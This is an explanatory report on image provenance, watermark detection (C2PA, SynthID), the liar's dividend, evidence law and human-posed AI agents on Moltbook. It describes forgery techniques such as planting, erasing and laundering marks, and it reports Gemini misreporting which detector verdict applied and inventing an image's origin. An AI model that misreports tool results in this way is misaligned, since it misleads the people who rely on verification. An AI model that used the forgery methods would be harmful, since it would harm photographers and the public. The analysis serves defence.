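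Later that month Nikon revoked every certificate it had issued between the launch and the suspension. It apologised to the service's first users in an email reproduced in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users*. Their credentials no longer counted as proof of origin, even on genuine photographs.

Time-stamps can sometimes preserve honest users' credentials. If a thief steals a key in March, the certificate authority can revoke just the signatures made after the theft, and older pictures keep their credentials. This couldn't help Nikon's customers, because the flaw had existed since the launch and an honest photograph could have the same date as a forgery. When Horshack planted authenticity marks to expose the flaw, the necessary response therefore invalidated everyone else's marks too.

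### Why other checkers kept accepting the forgeries

Revoking a certificate has an effect only if the reader's software checks whether the certificate is still valid. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* explains that the available verification tools had the code for this check but didn't run it by default. When Horshack and others turned the check on, his forgeries failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, a widely available tool, to turn it on by default. Nikon meanwhile switched off its own verification site for all its camera models, but it couldn't control anyone else's.

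The Content Authenticity Initiative's current documentation still lists the live check as off by default. Turning it on may not be enough for every file, because a signer can store the certificate authority's answer, such as "not revoked", in the manifest at the time of signing. By default, the software uses a stored answer before requesting a new one. The stored answer shows that the certificate was valid when the camera signed the file. That is normally enough for a reader, but not when the manufacturer later discovers that attackers could deceive the camera from the start.

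The service has not returned. In August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more, Nikon Imaging Cloud will be enhanced* (2026) described it as still disabled. Nikon released firmware 2.01 for the Z6III in October, but the change list in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) includes neither the authenticity service nor a fix for the multiple-exposure mode. According to the *Photo news* column, few people had probably used the flaw to spread fakes, since Content Credentials were still rare and the full extent of the problem took weeks to emerge. That is plausible, but the same flaw would do more harm once newsrooms and courts rely on signed photographs.

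The camera fingerprint could have exposed both forgeries. The first picture came from the other camera's sensor and the second from no sensor, and the black frame would have added almost no fingerprint because the pattern is weaker in darker images. An examiner with the signing camera would probably have found that its fingerprint didn't match either picture. A better-prepared forger could plant the fingerprint before the camera signs. The triangle test would be little use against this forger, who owns the camera and can estimate its fingerprint from any number of photographs without showing them to anyone.

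### Valid records that leave out AI

Horshack had to find a flaw in a camera, but Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) needed only ordinary signing software and an incomplete manifest. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, they generated 500 pictures with Stable Diffusion XL and watermarked them with Pixel Seal, a scheme from Meta that hides 256 bits in a finished picture. They then signed each picture in two ways. The accurate manifest listed the picture as created by an AI model. The misleading one listed only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" and left out the field for the picture's source.

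Both manifests were cryptographically valid, because a signature's validity doesn't depend on whether the signed statements are complete. Nemecek and colleagues call it an "integrity clash" when a valid record presents a picture as human work but the picture's watermark identifies it as AI-made. They uploaded one of the pictures to the Content Authenticity Initiative's checking site with each manifest. The site identified it as AI-generated with the honest manifest, but showed a human edit and no sign of AI with the misleading one. Both times, the site warned that it didn't recognise the signer, because the researchers had issued their own certificate. A commercial editing program with a trusted certificate would not trigger that warning.

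When a user tells the Content Authenticity Initiative's software that a picture is an edit, the software requires a parent ingredient (the file that was edited), so an attentive reader of the misleading record might notice that its history starts with a file of unknown origin. That is not evidence of AI, since most real photographs have no record either, but it differs from a history that leads back to a camera.

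Nemecek and colleagues proposed an audit to find such clashes by comparing the provenance record with the watermark. It counts a watermark as present if at least 75 percent of its bits are correct. The audit sorts images by whether they have a record, a watermark, both or neither, and divides those with both according to whether the record discloses the use of AI.

| Signed record | AI watermark | Label in the audit | Pictures tested |
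|---|---|---|---|
| None or invalid | Not found | Silent Zone | 500 |
| None or invalid | Found | Fragile Provenance | 500 |
| Valid | Not found | Authenticated Content | 0 |
| Valid, AI disclosed | Found | Verified Synthetic | 500 |
| Valid, AI not disclosed | Found | Authenticated Fake | 2,000 |

The 2,000 pictures in the last row are the same 500 in four versions: untouched, compressed as JPEGs, cropped by 10 percent and enlarged again, and put through a simulated screenshot. The researchers made these changes before signing the pictures. The audit chose the expected label for all 3,500 files.

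### What the perfect score measures

A fixed rule sets the audit's label based on whether the record is valid, whether it discloses AI use and whether a watermark is present. The score therefore measures how reliably the software obtained those three facts. Checking a signature is routine, so the main uncertainty was whether the Pixel Seal watermark would survive the edits. It survived easily, with at least 90 percent of its bits correct in every picture.

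Accidental detections were also unlikely, since random bits would reach the threshold of 192 correct bits out of 256 less than once in a quadrillion tries.

None of the 3,500 files contained a planted watermark. Every source picture was AI-generated, and the researchers had added every detected mark to identify the picture as such. If someone planted the same mark on a real photograph and signed it with editing software, the audit would label the photograph an "Authenticated Fake". The test included no such photographs, so its false positive rate of zero doesn't show how often the audit would make this mistake.

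The audit's threshold, 75 percent of message bits read correctly, allows such mistakes. In the planting attack that needs only one marked picture, the detector read an average of 83 percent of the bits correctly for Video Seal, another Meta watermark, though some forgeries would fall below the threshold. The attack's designers didn't test it on Pixel Seal.

Erasing is a more immediate problem. Photographs from a camera have no AI watermark, so nobody can tell when one has been stripped from an AI image, although Nemecek and colleagues argue that its absence is observable. The audit gives such a file its most favourable label, "Authenticated Content". Bulychev and colleagues erased watermarks by adding a second one, which left only 3 percent of Pixel Seal marks detectable. A forger who did this before signing would defeat the audit nearly every time. Nemecek and colleagues acknowledge that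 if a weaker watermark fails, nothing is left to contradict the misleading record, and they consider this arguably more dangerous than a clash between the record and the watermark.

The audit can still catch people who edit and sign AI pictures without knowing about the watermark or without bothering to remove it, and it takes little extra work because both checks already exist. This supports the claim that checking sites should look at both signals, but it doesn't justify the word "fake" in the label.

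### Which signal came first

The hash can help an examiner work out how a contradiction arose. Planting a watermark changes the pixels, which invalidates any credential the camera already signed. If a camera's credential is valid and a detector finds an AI mark in the same file, the mark must have been there when the camera signed, unless the detection is accidental or someone has stolen the camera's key. Perhaps the camera photographed an AI picture on a screen, or someone fed an AI picture into the camera, as Horshack did.

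To discredit a signed photograph by planting a watermark, someone therefore has to spread a copy with a provenance record that is invalid or missing, or have other software sign the altered copy. The photographer can respond by producing the original, which has a valid camera credential and no watermark. A later manifest that lists the original as an ingredient is weaker evidence, because software can check only the latest manifest's hash against the pixels. Like Alice with her uncompressed photographs, a photographer who expects a dispute should keep the originals.

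The next table lists common explanations for each combination of signals. "Camera record" means a valid credential that a camera signed for exactly this file, and "editing record" means a valid credential from software, with no mention of AI in the credential.

| Record | AI watermark | Innocent explanation | Hostile explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera record | Found | The detector made a rare error, or someone openly photographed an AI picture on display | Someone passed an AI picture through the camera, by way of a screen or a flaw in the firmware |
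| Camera record | Not found | An ordinary photograph | An AI picture without a mark, signed by a deceived camera or with a stolen key |
| Editing record | Found | Someone edited an AI picture in software that doesn't look for watermarks | The signer concealed that the picture was AI-made, or planted the mark on a real photograph before signing |
| Editing record | Not found | An ordinary edited photograph | An AI picture whose maker erased the mark and left AI out of the record |
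| Valid, AI disclosed | Found | An AI picture, or a photograph edited with AI and honestly labelled | Someone made a trivial AI edit to a real photograph to discredit it |
| Valid, AI disclosed | Not found | The generator adds no watermark, or editing damaged it before signing | Someone signed a false statement that a real photograph is AI-made |
| Missing or broken | Found | An AI picture that lost its record on social media | Someone planted the mark on a real photograph and so broke its record, or stripped the record |
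| Missing or broken | Not found | Most photographs in circulation | An AI picture with both signals erased, or a real photograph stripped of its record to make it look unproven |

How likely each explanation is depends on how common it is among disputed pictures. For the third row, suppose that 2 percent of the disputed AI pictures have an editing record and an intact mark, and that attackers have planted a mark on 1 percent of the disputed real photographs and then signed them with editing software. The likelihood ratio is then only 2. If real and AI-made pictures were equally common in these disputes, one in three of the "authenticated fakes" would be a real photograph.

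These percentages are invented, but there is reason to expect the ratio to fall as such audits spread. Forgers who want an AI picture to pass as real will learn to erase the watermark before signing, while someone who wants to discredit a real photograph has to leave the planted watermark in place. A conflict between the signed record and the watermark may therefore come to indicate planting more often than concealment.

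### When both signals agree

In both reversal attacks in the Microsoft study by Young and colleagues, the watermark and the provenance record are consistent with each other. In the first, a trivial AI edit gives a real photograph both an AI watermark and a record that discloses AI use. In the second, an AI-generated picture signed with a stolen certificate has a camera record and no watermark, like an ordinary photograph.

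An audit that looks for contradictions would pass the laundered picture as "Authenticated Content". Reporting the theft would help only if the reader's checker looked up the certificate's status. Horshack's forgeries stayed valid because checkers didn't do this.

The audit by Nemecek and colleagues would mislabel a photograph with a small AI edit, even if the edit was honestly disclosed. The Content Authenticity Initiative's documentation lists one code for media that an AI model created and another for media that someone altered with one, for instance by filling in part of a photograph. As Nemecek and colleagues describe it, the audit accepts only the first code as disclosure, so it would label the edited photograph an "Authenticated Fake". If it accepted both codes, it would instead mislabel the photograph as "Verified Synthetic". A more useful checker would report that someone used AI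 to edit a photograph, and would show the earlier version if the record includes it.

This attack also shows why an examiner can't just multiply the likelihood ratios of the two signals. Multiplication is valid if the signals vary independently among real pictures and among AI-made ones. Here, one click adds both, so the signed record contributes little beyond the watermark's evidence. Two signals give stronger evidence together when an attacker needs different resources to fake each one, such as a stolen key for the record and a marked picture for the watermark.

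Nemecek and colleagues suggest that signing software should check for an existing watermark before it signs a file. That would catch careless laundering of AI pictures earlier than an audit of published files would. But if the software refused to sign marked files, someone could plant a watermark in a real photograph to deny it a credential. The software could avoid this by signing the file, recording that it had found a watermark, and leaving the interpretation to the reader.

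Combining the signals is also of limited use while many pictures have neither. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey of AI image generators in which only 38 percent had adequate watermarking and 18 percent used C2PA-style labelling. A picture with no record and no watermark falls in the last row of the table and gives an examiner almost nothing to compare.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, as Daws (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Article 50 transparency rules enter force*. Its second paragraph requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. According to Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, an amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to comply. That period has ended, so the duty now applies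 to older systems too.

The Act does not prescribe particular layers, but its recitals mention watermarks, metadata, cryptographic proof of origin, logging and fingerprints, alone or in combination. Article 50 requires the chosen method to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Robustness concerns whether a mark survives, and the article does not separately require marks to be hard to plant. A company could therefore choose a watermark that is very hard to erase but easy to copy onto a real photograph.

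The duty to mark exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. An editing tool could therefore leave a negligible change unmarked, which would deny attackers the trivial edit, the easiest way to get a genuine AI mark onto a photograph. But the tool would still have to recognise which small edits matter.

A code of practice can help companies comply. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Independent experts drafted it, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). WSGR Data Advisor's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) describes its two parts. The first sets provenance requirements for companies that provide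 generative systems. The second covers those who use the systems and includes rules on visibly labelling deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Although the code is voluntary, Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling*, 2026).

If companies comply, more AI-made pictures will carry a mark from the start, so both finding a mark and finding none will become stronger evidence. But planting still limits how much a mark can prove, and requiring more companies to add marks does not by itself reduce planting.

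Ball's main complaint is that people who receive a marked picture often can't access a detector that reads the mark. Easier access would help them and let photographers discover early that someone had planted a mark on their work, but it would also let attackers test their forgeries.

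## What happens when authentic images are flagged or denounced as AI-made?

Google widened access to one such detector on 7 October 2026 by opening a public website that checks pictures, videos and sound files for its SynthID watermark. *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) presents the site as a way to identify content made with AI tools from Google or its partners.

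### Who uses SynthID

Google has marked more than 180 billion images and videos with its SynthID watermark since 2023 (Constantin, 2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). It put the total at over 20 billion pieces of content in late 2025, when it added a checker to its chatbot Gemini. OpenAI adopted the watermark in May 2026. The public detector also recognises it in content from the chipmaker Nvidia and the South Korean internet company Kakao, and Google expects to add Apple "soon". Meta and TikTok have their own marks and checking sites, according to EBU Spotlight (2026), so someone with a picture of unknown origin may have to try several sites.

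The detector's results establish less than many readers will assume. A positive result means that someone "made or edited" the file with AI, which covers both an invented scene and a photograph with a retouched sky. For a picture made with Grok, a chatbot outside the scheme, the site displayed the result "unlikely that this media was made with AI from a SynthID partner" and added that another company's tool might have made it (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). Google's help page for Gemini, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, is less cautious. It states that if Gemini finds no watermark, Google's AI did not create or edit the picture, although it also notes that many alterations can make a mark undetectable. EBU Spotlight's testers saw the detector miss a Google AI image that someone had photographed on a screen.

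Fact-checkers have nevertheless found the watermark useful. In July 2026 a picture of the US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed, covered in tubes, spread on Reddit and X. It was plausible because McConnell had been hospitalized in June and had rarely appeared in public since. Snopes found a SynthID mark in the picture, and eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026) called this an unusual real-world demonstration of such signals. The mark had survived repeated screenshots, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake*. A screenshot would not have copied a signed record. In September the British charity Full Fact used SynthID to check a picture of the home secretary in a keffiyeh, and *AI image of Shabana Mahmood wearing keffiyeh headscarf circulating online* (2026) traced it to OpenAI's tools. A year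 earlier, Google's watermark could not have been used to trace a picture to OpenAI.

Google now runs more than one million checks a day across Search, Gemini and Chrome. People mostly check pictures they already doubt, so even rare errors are likely to affect disputes.

### Faults in the detector and faults in the chatbot

Until October 2026, the public could check for the SynthID watermark from Google's own AI tools only through Gemini or another Google product. OpenAI opened a separate checking site that year, but it worked only for content from OpenAI's tools, according to EBU Spotlight. In Gemini, a detector examines the file and returns a verdict, and the chatbot then writes a reply. Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* says that Gemini checks for the watermark and uses "its own reasoning". A reply may therefore be wrong because the detector misread the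 file, because the chatbot attached the verdict to the wrong file, or because the chatbot never used the detector.

The White House's official X account posted a picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong, an activist arrested in Minneapolis, in which she was crying. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* describes how its reporters asked Gemini to check the pictures with SynthID and got three incompatible replies about the White House version on 22 January 2026.

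1. Gemini's first reply was that SynthID had found marks in the crying version and in a cropped, re-encoded copy of it. It identified Noem's version as the apparent original. The Intercept published a story on this basis.
2. Google could not reproduce the result and asked the reporters to try again. This time Gemini didn't mention SynthID. It called the crying version "an authentic photograph" and described Levy Armstrong as stoic.
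3. Less than an hour later, Gemini's reply was that SynthID had checked the picture and that Google's AI had not made it.

The error in the second reply came from the chatbot, since that reply cited no detector result and described the wrong expression. The first and third replies both cited SynthID, so either the detector changed its verdict on the same file or Gemini misreported one of the verdicts. Google never explained the difference, and without a separate detector the reporters could not tell which reply was right. The evidence that someone had altered the picture didn't depend on SynthID. Noem's version showed a different face, Levy Armstrong did not cry according to her lawyer, who had been present, and the White House described its own post as a meme.

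In July, Maarten Schenk of the fact-checking site Lead Stories isolated a fault of the second kind. He had noticed that Gemini reported a watermark in a video in one chat but none in the same video in another. To test this, he had Gemini make a picture of a confused robot and animate it, and he took a real photograph and a short video of a person. He then opened four chats, uploading the AI-made file first in two and the real one first in the others. Schenk reports in *Warning* that Gemini always repeated its answer about the first file, so it reported a watermark in two authentic files and none in two marked ones. The same thing happened when the first file was a picture and the second a video. After each question, Gemini displayed a message that it was connecting to a verification tool, so users had good reason to think the second reading was new.

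Google told Lead Stories on 16 July that it had fixed the fault worldwide, and Schenk's own tests appeared to confirm this. Before the fix, the error could have discredited a real photograph even without an attacker. Anyone could also have easily exploited it by uploading an AI picture before a real photograph, then taking a screenshot of Gemini calling the photograph AI-made. The July fault alone cannot explain the first reply in the Levy Armstrong case, because Gemini gave different verdicts on files within that chat.

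A chatbot can also correctly identify an AI-made image but invent details about its origin. Novak asked Gemini about an AI-made picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, a purple McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly identified it as AI-generated or edited, but added that the original photograph, without the mascot, was taken in March 2024 at a golf club in Florida. Novak couldn't find such a photograph. A watermark doesn't record what the original looked like, so the detector can't have supplied these details. Full Fact also published examples of chatbots giving wrong answers about AI images. Google objected that the study had used out-of-date models through a channel for developers, and OpenAI objected that its prompts had included links to posts instead of the image files.

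Other cases are harder to classify. In February the photographer Georg Berg reported that Gemini had labelled one of his photographs "Most or all of this image was edited or generated with Google AI." Berg (2026) states in *Novel Vulnerability Report* that he took it with a Canon camera, edited it in Adobe Lightroom without generative AI, and attached Content Credentials that recorded the edits. He proposed that Google check such records before labelling a picture, but Google's vulnerability programme rejected the proposal.

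Berg thinks the detector was misled by the sharp edges left by selective editing, together with textures such as beards and fabric. This is unproven and not especially likely. A watermark detector looks for a particular hidden signal rather than for pictures that seem artificial, and part of the explanation came from the same conversation with Gemini. If Berg had already checked another file in that chat, the fault that Schenk later found would be a simpler explanation. Berg offered Google the raw file, which a proper investigation would need. His proposal also has a practical gap, because he keeps the credentials for his pictures in Adobe's cloud. Gemini can now read Content Credentials, but according to Google's help page, it doesn't support records stored separately from the file.

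The clearest challenge to the detector itself came on 21 October, two weeks after the public launch, when Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's tool had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although those who posted them denied it. Google updated the detector after the investigation. The update makes a fault in the detector more plausible, but a politician's denial doesn't rule out a real mark. Whoever posts a picture may not know what an assistant or an editing app did to it, and "edited" covers changes that most people wouldn't think to mention. To find out which explanation is right, an examiner would need the original camera file and a copy from each later step. If the mark appears only after a certain program has saved the picture, that program probably added it. The detection is false if the original file triggers the detector and the camera uses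 no AI that adds the mark.

### Real events in pictures with genuine marks

A detector can work correctly and still lead people to the wrong conclusion. In March 2026, during the war that followed US and Israeli attacks on Iran, news outlets published a widely shared, sharp picture of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot seemed to have only four fingers on each hand, and fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found a SynthID mark in the image. Dawn's *AI-enhanced images of real events distort view of Mideast war* (2026), which carries AFP's report, explains why the fact-checkers didn't conclude that the scene was invented.

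A video of the same scene had been circulating since 2 March. Satellite images confirmed the location, and there were reports that day that Kuwait had shot down three American warplanes by mistake. AFP also found an earlier copy of the picture on Telegram, identical to the sharp one except that it was blurred and lacked the detail in the pilot's face. Verification tools rated this copy as real. Most likely, somebody used Google's AI to sharpen the blurred picture, and the AI invented the missing detail, including the hands. Both the watermark and the report that a pilot had landed there were accurate.

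The detector correctly found the mark, so lowering its false positive rate would not prevent this kind of mistake. An examiner has to ask separately whether AI changed the file and whether the event took place. The mark is strong evidence that AI changed the file but weak evidence about whether the event took place, since people use AI to enhance pictures of real events as well as to invent events. Finding the earlier copy resolved both questions.

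However, enhancement can mislead. AFP describes a picture of a real fire near Erbil airport in Iraq that also carried a SynthID mark, but the original showed a far smaller column of smoke. Somebody also enhanced a grainy frame from the video of federal agents shooting Alex Pretti in Minneapolis in January, and some people who saw the result thought the phone he was holding was a weapon. A fact-checker who reported only that these events were real would leave out the distortions, but labeling the images only as "AI" would encourage people to doubt the fire or the shooting.

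Ordinary publicity work can cause similar confusion. John Swinney, the leader of the Scottish National Party, shared a photograph from a press event in Edinburgh. The lettering on some signs was garbled, a familiar mark of AI generation, but agency photographs showed nearly the same scene with legible signs. According to Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online*, the party said that someone had quickly edited the picture to make a sunlit billboard clearer, and that the people in it were "100% real". It didn't answer a question about whether the editor had used AI.

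### Fabricated evidence that real injuries were staged

After the shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, in which 15 people died, someone used AI to discredit a victim without altering any authentic picture. Arsen Ostrovsky, an Israeli lawyer, had a head wound. He posted a photograph of himself covered in blood and gave a television interview at the beach with his head bandaged. An AI-generated picture then seemed to show him smiling while a make-up artist applied fake blood. Many people who shared it called him a "crisis actor", meaning someone paid to pretend to be injured. The picture received more than 41,000 likes on X.

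Full Fact's *Fake AI image of Bondi Beach victim having blood applied circulates online* (2025) found the SynthID mark through Google's reverse image search. It did not rely on the mark alone, because Google had told Full Fact that the mark doesn't show whether a picture is new or edited. It also cited visible errors: the printing on the man's T-shirt was garbled, his ear was the wrong shape, the bloodstains didn't match those in the interview, and an uncropped version showed people with mangled hands. Other tools wrongly indicated that the picture was real. Grok told users it was "consistent with a real photo", and a detection site gave it a zero percent probability of being AI-generated.

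Chesney and Citron saw exposure as the risk in producing altered footage. Here, exposure came within three days, but it did little harm to the people who shared the picture, and many viewers may never have seen the correction. The AI mark helped Ostrovsky, so anyone repeating the trick would do better to erase it or use a generator that doesn't add one.

### Has anyone planted a mark to discredit a real photograph?

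In April 2026 there was a public claim that someone had reverse-engineered SynthID and could both remove its mark from pictures and insert it into others. Google denied this. EBU Spotlight also mentions tools that internet users have built and claim can remove SynthID, but it doesn't report how well they work. Removal and insertion need separate tests, because a method that damages a mark may not be able to create one. A convincing test of insertion would use ordinary photographs, with their original files, and show that Google's own detector identifies them as marked after the attack. Dong and colleagues passed a test of this kind against Amazon's watermark, so the claim about SynthID isn't far-fetched, though a result for another company's mark doesn't settle the dispute.

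Google's editing tools add genuine marks, so an attacker may not need to reverse-engineer anything. The trivial edit that Young and colleagues describe could sometimes fail. Google's help page lists "Likely too small an edit" among the reasons Gemini may be unable to tell whether Google's AI changed a picture. The attacker can then make a slightly larger edit and check again. Gemini allows about ten image checks a day, which would hamper an oracle attack that needs thousands of queries but is enough to test whether an edit was large enough.

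So far, no one has publicly documented a case of someone deliberately planting a watermark on a real photograph to discredit it. In the incidents above, the known causes are a chatbot's mistakes and enhancement by people who seem to have wanted a clearer or more dramatic picture. This is only modest evidence that planting is rare, because a mark added to a real photograph by a genuine tool produces the same detector result whether the user wanted a brighter face or a pretext for denial. The original file would show that someone had edited the picture, but not why. A successful attack would probably be recorded as another unexplained false positive, like Berg's photograph.

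People may also have little need to plant a detection signal to discredit an authentic image. Days after the shooting of Alex Pretti, a video of an earlier encounter between him and federal agents emerged, and many commenters insisted that it was AI-made. A commentary by Adam Rose for Poynter (2026) describes this as part of a familiar pattern in which people deny an event, mention AI and move on. Someone who wants a verdict to cite can also try several detection tools, since they often disagree. NewsGuard tested five on 45 images, and for 35 of the images at least one tool disagreed with the rest. It warned that tools that label lightly retouched pictures as fully AI-generated give people a false basis for dismissing authentic evidence.

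### Do people believe the denial?

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether false claims of misinformation protect politicians. The researchers ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a politician's real scandal from a written report or a video, then read a response the researchers had written for that politician. Some responses suggested that nobody can tell what is true when fake stories and deepfakes are so common. Others tried to rally supporters by presenting the story as an attack by opponents.

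Both kinds of response raised support for the politician when the evidence was a written report, and they worked across party lines. They also helped the politician more than apologizing or staying silent did. They had little effect when the evidence was video. The claims did not reduce people's general trust in the media, which is evidence against the fear that each false denial makes audiences more cynical about everything.

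The result for video is reassuring but may be out of date. The experiments predate widely available, convincing video generators, so people had better reason then to think that a video was real. Commenters on the Pretti video are not a random sample, but their comments suggest that some people now reject video as well. The experiments also tested only a politician's word. A politician who could cite a positive result from Google's detector might succeed where a bare denial fails, because the evidence would seem to come from a neutral party.

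General warnings about deepfakes can make people doubt real video even when no one has called it fake. In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) ran two online experiments in which some participants were told about deepfakes before watching political videos. The information made them more likely to think a video was fake, even when it was real, and no better at spotting manipulated ones. A campaign that teaches people to look for AI may therefore increase the liar's dividend unless it also gives them a reliable way to recognise authentic material.

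A false label on authentic content has a similar effect, at least for text. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made, because they assume full AI automation*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain, with some human-written headlines labelled "AI-generated". The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less willing to share them, whether the headline was true or false and whether a human or AI had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of a "false" label.

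People took the label to mean that AI had written the whole article with no human involvement. When the researchers defined it as meaning that AI had only helped, the scepticism largely disappeared. Readers could make a similar assumption about photographs, since someone who sees "made or edited with AI" may remember only "made". If so, a checking site could limit the damage from both accidental and planted marks by showing what changed, when that is known. But the effect may not be the same size for photographs, because readers can check a headline's claim elsewhere, whereas a photograph is often itself the evidence. None of these three studies tested an authentic photograph with a false watermark reading, which is the case that matters most for planting.

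### Who has to prove it in court?

Lawyers have already cast doubt on recordings in court without offering evidence that they were fake. In a lawsuit over a fatal crash, the driver's family wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the safety of Tesla's driving software. Tesla's lawyers would not confirm that the recordings were genuine, arguing that Musk, as a public figure, was the subject of many deepfakes. In 2023, a California judge called this argument deeply troubling because it would let famous people avoid responsibility for anything they had said on record, and tentatively ordered Musk to answer questions under oath.

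Courts also face the opposite danger, that fabricated recordings will be passed off as real. In 2025 another California judge ended a housing lawsuit, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video as witness testimony. A rule on deepfakes therefore has to stop a party from casting doubt on any recording merely by calling it a deepfake, without letting fabricated recordings in too easily.

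US federal courts still apply Rule 901(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a general rule that predates deepfakes. It requires the party offering an item to produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party claims. Testimony from a witness that a photograph shows what she saw is usually enough. The judge doesn't have to be convinced that the photograph is authentic, and the jury settles any remaining dispute. The committee that advises on these rules has considered changing the burden when a party alleges AI fabrication. It has considered a draft of its own and a proposal from the former federal judge Paul Grimm and the lawyer and computer scientist Maura Grossman.

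| Rule | What the challenger must show | What the party offering the item must then show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(a) | No fixed requirement | Enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find the item authentic | In force |
| Committee's draft Rule 901(c) | Enough evidence to support a finding that AI fabricated all or part of it | That it is more likely than not authentic | Held in reserve in 2025 |
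| Grimm and Grossman's proposal | That a jury could reasonably find AI alteration or fabrication | That its value as evidence outweighs its prejudicial effect | Not adopted |

The draft would stop a lawyer from triggering an inquiry just by saying "deepfake", so it would have blocked Tesla's argument at the first step. In 2025 the committee decided not to publish it for comment but to keep it ready in case deepfakes became a serious problem in court. Some members doubted that the existing rules were failing. A Louisiana law from the same year instead requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it, which gives the first check to the person who has the file and can most easily ask where it came from.

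Under the draft, a planted watermark would be a more effective challenge to an authentic photograph than a bare denial. A positive SynthID reading might well be enough to support a finding of fabrication, and the photographer's side would then have to show that the picture was more likely authentic than not. They could still succeed if the other evidence strongly favoured authenticity. This would be harder if the only other evidence were the photographer's word, and much easier if she had kept the original file with its signed record. A lawyer with the picture of the pilot in Kuwait should offer the blurred copy, because AI did fabricate part of the sharp one.

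The committee did publish another proposal, Rule 707, on machine output. Output offered without an expert witness would have to meet the usual standards of reliability for expert testimony if an expert giving the same opinion would have had to meet them. The comment period closed in February 2026, and under the normal timetable the rule could not take effect before December 2027. It would probably cover a detector's verdict on a photograph. The party relying on that verdict would need to show that the method is reliable and that the system applied it reliably to this file. That would be very hard to do with a screenshot of a Gemini chat, given the faults of January and July.

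But Rule 707 might not help when the burden shifts. The rules of evidence mostly don't bind federal judges when they decide whether evidence is admissible, so a judge applying the draft Rule 901(c) could consider a detector reading that the jury wouldn't be allowed to see. Because of a doubtful reading, the photographer could then have to prove that her picture is real.

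## What changes when the signal concerns an AI agent's actions?

A photographer who has to prove that her picture is real needs evidence of where one file came from. If an AI agent seems to have deleted a company's customer records, the company has to find out both who issued the command and whether the deletion was harmful. The command could have come from the agent, an employee using the agent's account or an intruder, and the deletion may have been something a manager asked for. A monitor can be right about who issued the command but wrong about whether the deletion was harmful, or the reverse.

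Observers may be mistaken about who acted because an agent is passing as a person, for instance to use a website that bars automated visitors. People may also pose as agents, to blame a machine for something or to make machines look more remarkable than they are.

### People posing as agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness and founding a religion about crustaceans. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, shared a post that called for private spaces where people couldn't watch the bots talk. Business Today (2026) reports that MIT Technology Review later found that a person posing as a bot had written the post.

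People could easily pose as AI agents on Moltbook. *Hacking Moltbook*, by researchers at the cloud security company Wiz, reports that the platform had no way to check whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script. About 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million registered agents, an average of about 88 each. A misconfigured database also exposed the secret tokens that agents used to log in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* calls such a token effectively an agent's proof of identity, so anyone who copied one could act as that agent. Wiz's researchers were also able to change an existing post. Moltbook fixed the flaws within hours of hearing from Wiz, but an owner could plausibly claim that a stranger was responsible for anything the owner's agent had posted before then.

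A person may also be behind a post that a model wrote. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes MIT Technology Review's description of the bots' posts as "more puppetry than autonomy", because people created the accounts and supplied the prompts. Those who acted may therefore include the model that produced the words, the person who asked for them and the owner of the account, which a detector that labels posts only as "human" or "AI" cannot show.

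### The rhythm of the posts

Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate agents that ran by themselves from those that people were directing. Moltbook's agents used OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at set intervals, typically of four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post fairly regularly, while a person who prompted it at odd moments would disturb the rhythm. The measure is

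coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the intervals between posts / average interval

If an agent posts at intervals of 4, 4.5, 3.5 and 4 hours, the coefficient is about 0.1. If it posts four times within half an hour and then once more after nearly 16 hours, the average interval is still about four hours, but the coefficient is well above 1.

Li labelled accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous by this measure, 54.8 percent were human-influenced and 29.9 percent were unclear. The remaining accounts, 82 percent of the total, had posted too little to classify.

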